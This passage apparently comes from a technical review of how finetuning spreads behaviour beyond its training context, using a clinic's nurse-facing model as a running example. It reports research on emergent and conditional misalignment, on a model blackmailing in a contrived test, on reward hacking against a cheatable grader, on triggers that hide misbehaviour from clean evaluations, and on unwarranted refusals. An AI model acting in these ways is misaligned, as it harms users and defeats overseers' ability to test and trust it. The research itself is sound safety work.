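The effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an archaic name. At most 10% of the models' replies to Michael's general questions then showed a nineteenth-century persona. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. The persona now appeared in 71.9% of Qwen's replies to Michael and 77.3% of Gemma's, but rarely in replies to anyone else.

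Simply counting the evidence wouldn't predict this, because the modern names should be evidence against a nineteenth-century author. An inference account could explain it if it included narrower hypotheses. When the dataset has only Michael's examples, "this assistant uses old names for birds" explains them all. Adding James's and Alice's examples rules that out, which makes "Michael is talking to someone from the nineteenth century" a stronger candidate.

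Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation that uses a regression model rather than characters. In Michael's examples, the bird question and his name always occur together, and regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favours placing the weight for the old-fashioned behaviour on the question. The added examples contain the question without that behaviour, so the weight shifts to the name. This could explain when the trait appears, but not why training on old bird names should also produce other behaviour typical of the century they come from.

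Another dataset from the weird generalization work is closer to a case where independent clues combine. It mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. Many people like Wagner, so that answer alone barely narrows down the author, but the 90 together point to one man. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained on this data for their name, using the formatting instruction that marked the 90 questions. The models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the open questions were misaligned. An ideal reasoner should be almost certain after 90 clues, unless its prior odds were extremely low, so the models seem to have made the inference only partially.

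### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Models can also pick up traits from text in which people can find no clue about its author. Cloud and colleagues discovered this and named it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) replicated it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats" and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and finetuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student then favoured cats when asked about its favourite animal.

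The researchers explain this through activations, the values that a model's layers compute as it processes text. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, which slightly affects the numbers it writes. Finetuning on those numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction, which also produces a liking for cats in the student. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations before it wrote its sequences, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the trait.

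Blank and colleagues could also predict which animal preferences students would learn from numbers. For four of the 16 animals they tried, adding the animal's direction to the model's activations produced no preference, and students didn't learn those four from numbers either. The effect rarely carries over to a different model, which would represent the same animal differently.

Subliminal learning could still be inference in a formal sense. A cat-loving copy of the model might be slightly more likely to produce a particular sequence of numbers, even if no person could see the difference. But asking what sort of character would write that sequence wouldn't suggest a love of cats, so the persona selection model wouldn't predict the result.

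The dependence on training method is a bigger problem for an inference account, because the evidence in the data was the same whichever method was used. Students trained with plain gradient descent reached a loss about as low as those trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, but they didn't acquire the trait. Full finetuning also failed to pass on the trait in all three models the researchers tested, while LoRA worked. Another team produced subliminal learning with plain gradient descent by tuning its settings, though Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

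Subliminal learning doesn't explain the other results either. The original and classroom code datasets have identical answers, and so the same hidden traces, yet training on them produces very different models. The bird names came from a book, not a model. Hunter and colleagues transferred traits from Qwen3-8B to a Llama model, although subliminal learning normally requires a teacher and student with the same starting weights.

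### Dropping examples or replacing them

Developers often try to prevent an unwanted trait by deleting the training examples that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, investigates why this works poorly. The researchers finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of another model, Olmo 3, and varied the source of the answers.

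The model finetuned on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro often doubted that the year was 2026 when it summarised documents from that year. It also used blackmail in a highly contrived test. Neither trait persisted when the researchers used Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

They then looked for the examples responsible. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on just those prompts removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts on which either model had played a role.

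Inference about the assistant's character explains this. Dropping the 734 prompts removes some of the evidence that the assistant doubts dates, but the other 9,266 answers still come from Gemini and are evidence of its character. Replacing the answers adds evidence against that character.

However, the replacements also teach the model directly how to handle dates, which might be enough without any inference about character. Google DeepMind couldn't tell whether the remaining answers worked through a persona or through milder instances of the trait that the filter had missed. The researchers also doubted that a single "Gemini" character explained all the traits. A third trait, expressing distress after a user repeatedly calls the model wrong, depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on who wrote the answers. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, since the two Gemini models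 started from different weights.

These results suggest that the model might still leave out warnings even if the clinic deletes the answers that lack them. Asking the pharmacists to rewrite those answers for patients would probably work better.

### Why a general change might be easier

Another explanation, which doesn't involve an author, is that the optimiser may find a general rule more easily than a narrow one. The rules "do harm" and "do harm when asked for code" fit the insecure-code examples equally well, just as "answer briefly" and "answer nurses briefly" both fit the clinic's examples. Soligo, Turner and colleagues state this view in the title of a 2026 paper, "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard", which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites.

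Traces inside narrowly finetuned models fit this explanation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models, trained on material such as false facts, bad advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and the model it was finetuned from on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between their activations over the first five tokens. They then scaled up this average difference and added it to the finetuned model's activations as it wrote. With this addition, one model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

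An AI agent that could see these traces identified the general aim of the finetuning for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces left by finetuning come from overfitting. If all the examples share a theme, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that theme on every input. Cancelling the shift made three small models worse at predicting their finetuning data, as expected, and made two of them better at predicting unrelated text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten finetuning texts greatly weakened the traces, though one model then learned its false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the problem seems to come from narrow data more than from finetuning in general.

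A constant shift explains why a dataset's subject can show up in unrelated conversations. It doesn't obviously explain why the classroom control gives a different result, since every answer there is still insecure code. The idea that general changes are easier to find doesn't obviously explain this either, because the same general change should be just as easy to find whatever the user's purpose.

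Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested what determines how far a behaviour spreads. They finetuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then compared the share of such answers on that subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the share on another, $p_{\text{out}}$. Across models and most training settings, the two shares stayed close to a straight line:

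$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the behaviour increases in the other subject as it increases in the first.

Penalising large weights more heavily mostly moved models along the line and barely changed its slope. So if general changes are easier, a preference for small weights is unlikely to be the whole reason. For unsafe answers, the choice of which layers to train did affect the slope. When models were trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. The examples were the same, so the evidence they contain can't explain the difference. For sycophancy,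 the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour spread almost completely.

### Where the explanations meet

The persona selection model and the activation studies may describe the same process at different levels. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, an instruction that gave a model a trait worked largely by shifting its activations by a constant amount, and narrow finetuning produced constant shifts too. Selecting a persona could therefore amount to learning such a shift. Considering what a model would infer from the training examples is most useful for predicting the direction of the change in its behaviour, as with the classroom request and the bird names. The size of the change also depends on the optimiser, the layers trained and the other examples in the dataset.

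None of these experiments kept the author fixed and varied only the reader, which is the comparison the clinic most needs. The classroom control comes closest, because it changes what the user asks for and why. It suggests that the clinic could try stating in every training prompt that the user is a nurse. Even a writer who normally explains everything might leave out a warning that a nurse already knows, so the omission would be weaker evidence about how to respond to patients.

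## Whether trained behaviour stays in its training context

The clinic trained its model on questions from nurses and now needs to know how it will answer patients. The clinic can't tell from its 500 training examples, because finetuning minimises the loss on those examples and none of them came from a patient.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

The clinic's examples are all brief answers to nurses, so they fit the rules "answer briefly" and "answer nurses briefly" equally well. How the finetuned model answers patients therefore depends on what it was like before finetuning, the training method and any other training data.

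The model also receives only text, not the user's job. Nurses' questions probably share several features, such as short phrasing, drug abbreviations and a system prompt that names the ward. Training the model to answer nurses briefly could therefore teach it to respond to any one of these features, or to any combination of them. Suppose a patient's daughter copies "amoxicillin 500 mg TDS" from a discharge letter, where TDS means three times a day, and asks whether her father can take it with his other tablets. Her question contains an abbreviation but none of the other features. If the model learned to leave out warnings whenever a question contains abbreviations, she will get an answer meant for a nurse.

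Developers of general assistants have the same problem on a larger scale. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that training data shows that a behaviour should occur, but rarely shows the full range of cases where it should and shouldn't. Developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose, and the prompts in a chunk often share an accidental feature that can become a cue for the behaviour. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something about the question had apparently triggered the habit of correcting people. Claude Opus 4.5 mistook a worried message about a child locked in a room for a riddle.

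Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search. It generates prompts from combinations of features, scores the model's responses for a particular kind of failure, and then favours the features that appeared in the worst cases. In four of the seven models tested, all 75 final prompts led to unwarranted refusals. For Opus 4.5, only 1% did. Because the search was designed to find failures, these percentages don't show how often ordinary users meet them. When the researchers reworded the prompts, average failure rates generally stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures didn't depend only on exact wording.

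Murray and colleagues traced many of the failures in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to patterns in the SFT examples. Later reinforcement learning hadn't removed these failures.

### How contrasting examples tie a behaviour to a cue

The clinic could make the model less likely to answer patients briefly by adding examples from outside the original training context, such as patients' questions with full answers. The rule "answer everyone briefly" would then no longer fit the training data.

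Clarke and colleagues measured how much such contrast can matter. In their bird-name experiment, adding modern names for James and Alice tied a nineteenth-century persona to requests from Michael. They call this effect homeopathic learning, because diluting the examples strengthens their influence. (Homeopathy itself, they note, is a pseudoscience.)

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, finetuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the finetuned copy answered Michael in German 72.0%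 of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

The extra training steps don't explain this. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many of his lists produced at most 4.0%.

The researchers' regression model puts numbers on how contrasting examples shift weight from the task to the name. Let $w$ be the weight on the task of continuing a list and $v$ the weight on the name Michael. The $n_p$ examples from the German-speaking model contain both features, so $w + v$ should be close to 1 for them. The $n_c$ contrasting examples contain the task without the name, so $w$ should be close to 0 for them. Fitting the model then amounts to minimising

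$$n_p(1-w-v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,w^2 + c\,v^2$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the contrasting tasks resemble Michael's. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the penalties on the two weights. A name is a small part of a prompt, so its weight would have to be large to have much effect, and this makes $c$ much bigger than $a$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $n_p(1-w-v) = (a+q\,n_c)\,w = c\,v$, and solving for $v$ gives

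$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

An ordinary question from Michael contains his name but no list, so $v$ is the share of the trait that should appear in the reply.

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 of Michael's lists and nothing else, $v$ is 0.03, because nearly all the weight goes to the task. With 100,000 closely matching lists from other users, the weight can no longer go to the task, and $v$ rises to 0.76. This is close to the observed 72.0%, but they chose the constants, so the general pattern is better evidence than the exact figures.

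The pattern holds up fairly well. For a fixed $n_p + n_c$, the formula predicts the strongest effect for a mixture. In sets of 30,000 lists, the rate of German replies peaked at 58.7% when Michael's lists made up 30% of the data, and fell to 0% when they made up all of it. Removing the names from the prompts also removed the effect in all nine settings the researchers tried. Replacing all the contrasting lists with general instructions, which corresponds to a $q$ near 0, also eliminated the German replies.

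However, without contrasting examples, the formula caps $v$ at about 0.03, no matter how many lists come from Michael. Gemma-3-4b-it exceeded that limit, learning the trait from about 50,000 of his lists alone. The optimiser also affects the result. With plain gradient descent, Qwen3-8B learned the nineteenth-century persona from the bird names but didn't associate it with Michael.

Contrast in the training data can also confine a behaviour that would otherwise appear everywhere. In another experiment by the same researchers, training on risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned on every prompt. When they added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instruction data, the model was misaligned only on prompts with the trigger.

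The clinic wants to confine its nurse-style answers in this way, so it should probably include paired examples in which a patient and a nurse ask about the same drug and get different answers. In the bird-name experiment, the contrast worked best when the added examples gave modern names for the same species, and general instruction data had no effect. The clinic would also have to watch for accidental cues. If all the patients' examples came through a web form and all the nurses' through a ward terminal, the model could learn to distinguish the interfaces instead of the people.

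### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep an unwanted trait out of ordinary use without changing the answers in the training data. Developers use a system prompt in the training examples to instruct the model to show the trait, then leave that prompt out when they deploy the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* finetuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary finetuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals, even on unrelated questions. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary lower case.

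The method also works when only some of the training examples show the trait. The researchers trained a model on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, and used the Spanish prompt only with the Spanish ones. After training, the model answered in French when it had no system prompt.

The researchers suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This is consistent with how the SFT loss works. Suppose a model would normally start one in 1,000 answers in Spanish. A Spanish first word then adds $-\ln 0.001$, or 6.9, to the loss, which training can greatly reduce by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the system prompt has already raised the probability to 0.99, the same word adds only 0.01.

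A two-stage experiment supports this account. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then finetuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well at suppressing Spanish as asking for Spanish outright, although it hadn't worked before the model learned about Bob. "You are Alice" was noticeably less effective at suppressing capitals, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

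Inoculation also reduces emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated it in models trained on insecure code, though the models still wrote insecure code. A longer prompt that described the model's code as often having subtle errors also worked, but a near copy that didn't mention errors did not. The classroom version of the insecure-code data probably works the same way as inoculation.

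For the clinic, a suitable prompt might be "The reader is a trained nurse who needs no warnings". Nobody seems to have tested inoculation on omissions of this kind. A *research note on selective inoculation* points out that developers have to know about an unwanted trait before they can write a prompt for it. The clinic could easily think of missing warnings but might never think of the local drug names. An inoculation prompt can also affect other traits. In GPT-4.1, the prompt against Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals.

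### What ordinary evaluations miss

Inoculation and added data can make a model look well behaved in tests while leaving the unwanted behaviour in place in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They found it with a classroom framing and after three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, further finetuning on harmless data, and inoculation.

Researchers finetuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the dataset, the model gave no misaligned answers to the researchers' standard open-ended questions. But when they changed the road trip in "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

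Insecure code had a larger effect. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, and even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. Adding a system prompt that asked for every answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, raised the rate to 25.0%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. The prompt brought back the same broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code alone produces, in answers that weren't about code.

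Finetuning on harmless data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o's rate under the Python prompt was only 0.41%, although the original model's was zero.

Inoculation had the least predictable results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the dataset of 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt. When given the training prompt, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, so the shared words seem to have mattered more than the meaning. Results varied a lot between training runs, and a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona when the inoculation prompt was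 worded differently.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that finetuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's behaviour in general and by tying behaviour to features of the training context. The remedies mainly reduce the general shift. Two changes to the training data weakened the tie to context, at least in some models. After GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, its answers to the open questions under the training prompt were misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each false answer in the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

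This limits what a developer can conclude from a clean test. Suppose a model misbehaves 22.3% of the time when a certain cue is present and never otherwise, and each test prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the cue. The chance of seeing a failure in 800 independent prompts is $1 - (1 - 0.000223)^{800}$, or about 16%. If no prompt contains the cue, the chance is zero, however long or varied the test is. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

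Because the clinic has its own training data, it can list the features that nurses' questions share, add them to patients' questions one at a time, and check whether the answers leave out warnings. Someone who downloads a finetuned model without its training data can only guess which features to test.

### Distance from the default persona

When the training data doesn't determine how widely a behaviour should apply, Zhao and colleagues argue that its spread depends on how much the persona in the training context resembles the model's default persona. In their persona hierarchy model, they assume that the default persona influences behaviour in every context and that more specific personas sit on top of it. Training in a context close to the default would then change the part shared across contexts, and the new behaviour would spread, while training with a very different persona would mostly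 change behaviour in that context.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers finetuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

For the main experiment, they finetuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins, which they chose because of a case at OpenAI;
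- reasoning briefly about maths problems;
- sycophancy, tested by whether the model confirms a user's wrong answer;
- reward hacking, or exploiting how an answer is scored instead of doing the task.

The experiment used 120 models, each trained to show one of eight behaviours under one of 15 system prompts. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to one describing an amnesiac who wakes up every day without a past. Each model was tested under its own training prompt and under the other prompts, except those that explicitly asked for the behaviour.

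Let $B(s)$ be the average score for the trained behaviour under system prompt $s$, $s_{\text{tr}}$ the training prompt and $S$ the set of other prompts. The narrowness of the behaviour is

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

For example, a model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, so its narrowness was 16.6 points. A value near zero means either that the behaviour spread almost completely or that the model never learned it.

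The researchers measured distance from the default persona before any finetuning. They ran each model on 10,000 web texts, with and without a given system prompt, and averaged its activations at the last input token in each condition. The distance was one minus the cosine similarity between the two averages, using the middle layers.

Greater distance was associated with narrower behaviour. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounted for about half of the variance in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training contexts. It doesn't estimate how far a particular behaviour will spread.

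They also looked for the two kinds of persona inside the models. In one layer of a finetuned model, they replaced the activations with those from before finetuning, either at the system prompt or at the markers that open the assistant's turn. Replacing them at the system prompt removed more of the behaviour when it was narrow, while replacing them at the markers removed more when it was broad. Those markers are the same in every conversation, which fits the idea of a shared persona.

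### Changing the distance

A correlation could arise because unusual system prompts are easier to recognise, so the researchers also directly changed the distance between the personas and the default. In one experiment they finetuned Qwen3-4B twice, first on one behaviour without a system prompt and then on another under a persona prompt. The first round tended to move the personas closer to the default, and the second behaviour then spread further. After training on goblins, for instance, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

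The largest drops in narrowness came when both rounds taught the same behaviour. The narrowness of goblin mentions fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points, though the first round alone had already made the model mention goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. A second round under a persona prompt raised this to 68.0%, which is more informative than the drop in narrowness. Without the first round, the same training had produced goblin mentions in only 0.4% of answers outside its context.

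In a cleaner experiment, the researchers changed the distance without teaching any of the target behaviours. They prompted the model to act as a playful and nerdy mentor and trained it to reproduce its own default responses to 8,000 web texts. This reduced the mentor's distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the target behaviours under the mentor prompt as before. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions.

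The comparisons only partly fit the theory. When the researchers matched the persona of an "echo" to that of the amnesiac, the mentor's distance hardly changed, as intended. But the narrowness of sycophancy learned under the mentor prompt fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points. Some of the effect must therefore come from extra finetuning of almost any kind. Distance appears to matter, but the behaviour and the training history also matter.

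Developers often finetune a model in several rounds, so the earlier rounds could matter in practice. If the clinic starts with an assistant that someone else has already finetuned, the behaviour learned from the same 500 examples may spread differently than it would in the original model.

### Holding the default persona in place

If spread comes from changes to the default persona, a developer could try to prevent those changes during training. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularization, which adds a KL penalty to the SFT loss:

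$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

The SFT loss applies under the training prompt. The penalty applies to inputs $x$ with no system prompt ($s_\emptyset$) and grows as the answer probabilities $p_\theta$ move away from those of the original model, $p_0$. The model's behaviour can therefore change under the training prompt as long as it stays the same when there is no system prompt.

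The researchers tested this with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", where behaviours had spread easily. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each behaviour, with and without the penalty.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 | 61.0 | 39.4 | 4.5 |
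| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 | 64.0 | 50.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 24.5 |

The penalty covered only the default context, but it also protected other personas that were absent from training. This is good evidence for a shared component. The penalty did little or no harm in the training context.

A simpler version, which mixes in answers the original model gives without a system prompt, worked about as well. Those answers are contrasting examples, like Clarke and colleagues' lists from other users. The method's success therefore doesn't prove that models have a hierarchy of personas, since a model that had learned to rely on the system prompt as a cue would produce the same results.

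The penalty can also hide bad behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with an arbitrary session number as the system prompt. After ordinary finetuning, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with the number and 48.8% without it. Adding the penalty raised the first rate to 68.8% and cut the second to 3.3%. A tester who didn't know the number would have seen far fewer misaligned answers with the penalty, even though it made them more common when the number was present.

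The method had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that it could cheat. Ordinary training led to cheating in 42–55% of answers, depending on the system prompt. Adding the penalty in the default context cut cheating to at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour the model produces, and the penalty kept the model from producing answers that cheat. In SFT, the examples contain the behaviour, so the model still learns it in the training context.

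All the contexts in this study are system prompts, which a model can easily tell apart. A nurse and a patient who use the same website might have the same system prompt and differ only in how they write. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to such implicit contexts. To use the penalty there, the clinic would have to apply it to patients' questions and keep the model's answers close to the original assistant's.

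### Spread from one subject to another

The training context can also be a subject, such as medicine. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line, with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ on the inverse normal scale ($\Phi^{-1}$), that predicts how common a behaviour will be on another subject from how common it is on the training subject. For 14 pairs of subjects, the line explained at least 90% of the variance across their five models when training could change every layer. Models left out of the fit were harder to predict, and for them the line explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe answers.

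In an invented example, a developer wants a behaviour on one subject only, and the line has $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.7$. If 90% of answers on the training subject show the behaviour, about 65% do on the other subject. A lower learning rate might reduce the share on the training subject to 50%, and the share on the other subject would then fall to 31%. Getting the other subject down to 8% would mean accepting only 10% on the training subject, so moving along the line reduces spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less.

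Most ordinary training settings had this effect. The researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, as well as the number of passes, the amount of data, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the rank of LoRA, which limits how complex a change to the weights can be. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay or the LoRA rank altered the slope by at most 0.13 for any pair of subjects. This may be because these settings affect how far training goes but still let it change the same parts of the model. If the easiest way for a model to learn to give unsafe medical advice is to become less careful in general, a smaller change would still make it somewhat less careful about everything.

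Restricting training to particular layers had a larger effect. In the same model, training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. Across the five models, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons.

A shallower slope reduces the spread only when the behaviour appears in more than half of the model's answers on the training subject. In the invented example, if the behaviour appears in 90% of those answers, lowering $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.4 cuts the spread from 65% to about 50%. If it appears in 50% of them, lowering $\beta$ makes no difference, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is zero. If it appears in 10%, lowering $\beta$ raises the spread from 8% to 16%.

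Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why later layers have this effect. Features that influence behaviour on every subject may be easier to reach from earlier layers. To look into this, they added a direction for unsafe behaviour to the activations of one layer at a time, without changing any weights. The middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no steady trend with depth. Knowing where a behaviour is easiest to switch on is therefore not enough to predict how the effects of training there will spread.

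Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained, and they suggest that it generalises more easily. The form of the prompts may also contribute. In the training examples they print, users introduce themselves by name and state a mistaken belief, whether the subject is law or medicine. If the test prompts have the same form, a model that learned to agree when someone states a belief would do so in every subject. That rule could be narrow and still look broad, because the researchers defined the context by subject.

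The same problem would arise with audiences. Mukherjee and colleagues varied what people asked about, but not who was asking or who the demonstrators were writing for. A nurse and a patient can ask about the same drug, so a model that keeps its behaviour within one subject could still give both the same answer.

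## Tuning for one group and its effect on others

The clinic's finetuning for nurses could help other users, harm them or make no difference to them. A hospital doctor who wants to check a dose quickly benefits from the brief answers. A visitor who asks about opening hours gets the same reply as before. A patient's daughter no longer gets the warning about cold remedies.

An average rating over all users can hide losses for one group. Suppose 100 doctors rate the new answers one point higher than the old ones, and 50 patients rate them two points lower. The average stays the same, although a third of the people are worse off. To find such a loss, a developer has to decide which groups to check and compare each group's ratings before and after finetuning.

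### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Researchers often make this comparison with opinion surveys, which record how people in each group answered. They ask a model to answer as a member of one group, repeat the question many times, and measure how much the model's answers differ from the group's.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, from 1 for "not at all" to 4 for "very much". In one group, 10% of people choose 1, 20% choose 2, 30% choose 3 and 40% choose 4. The model chooses the same answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The normalized Wasserstein distance compares the running totals of these shares. After each of the first three answers, the totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the group, and 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the model. The gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.0. The largest possible sum is 3, which would occur if everyone in the group chose 1 and the model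 always chose 4. Dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.33.

For a question with $K$ ordered answers, the formula is

$$\hat{W}_1(P,Q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the share of the group that chose answer $k$ or a lower one, and $F_Q(k)$ is the same share for the model. Zero means that the two sets of answers match exactly, and 1 means that they are as far apart as possible. Confusing "very much" with "not at all" costs three times as much as confusing it with the answer next to it, which a simple count of mismatches would miss.

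A low distance doesn't show that the model has captured the group's range of views. If the model in the example always chose 3, its distance would be (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.27. That is lower than 0.33, even though 70% of the group chose other answers.

### Finetuning for the worst-served profiles

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, finetuned models for the people the models represented worst, then checked how this affected everyone else. They used data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions. They divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and kept the 63 combinations with at least ten respondents each: 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American. They call these combinations "personas", but "profiles" avoids confusion with a model's own character.

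The test question was "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The researchers asked three models the question 100 times per profile: Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The survey wave had no Polish data, so they used Slovakia in place of Poland.

No model did best on its home country. Qwen, from China, was furthest from the Chinese respondents, with an average distance of 0.436, because it answered around 7 or 8 for people who mostly answered 1 or 2. Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone. Bielik was the most accurate overall, with average distances of 0.173 for China, 0.249 for Slovakia and 0.288 for the United States.

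The researchers then finetuned Bielik and Qwen with LoRA, each on the five profiles it represented worst. They ranked profiles by the lower end of a confidence interval, so that a group with few respondents wouldn't qualify by chance. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. Each training example paired a profile and a survey question with the answer that people with that profile had chosen most often. There were 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and training took less than 15 minutes. None of the examples concerned religion, so the models couldn't memorise the answer to the test question.

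Bielik's distance fell for all five target profiles, by an average of 16.8%. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289. Across the 58 other profiles, it rose by an average of 0.019, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.325 after correction for multiple tests). A developer who saw only these results might have concluded that the finetuning had helped the target groups without harming others.

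The results by country show all three outcomes. A positive change means that the model moved further from the real respondents.

| Model and group | Profiles | Average change in distance | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, American targets | 5 | −0.058 | 5 | 0 |
| Bielik, other Americans | 12 | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |
| Bielik, Slovaks | 23 | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
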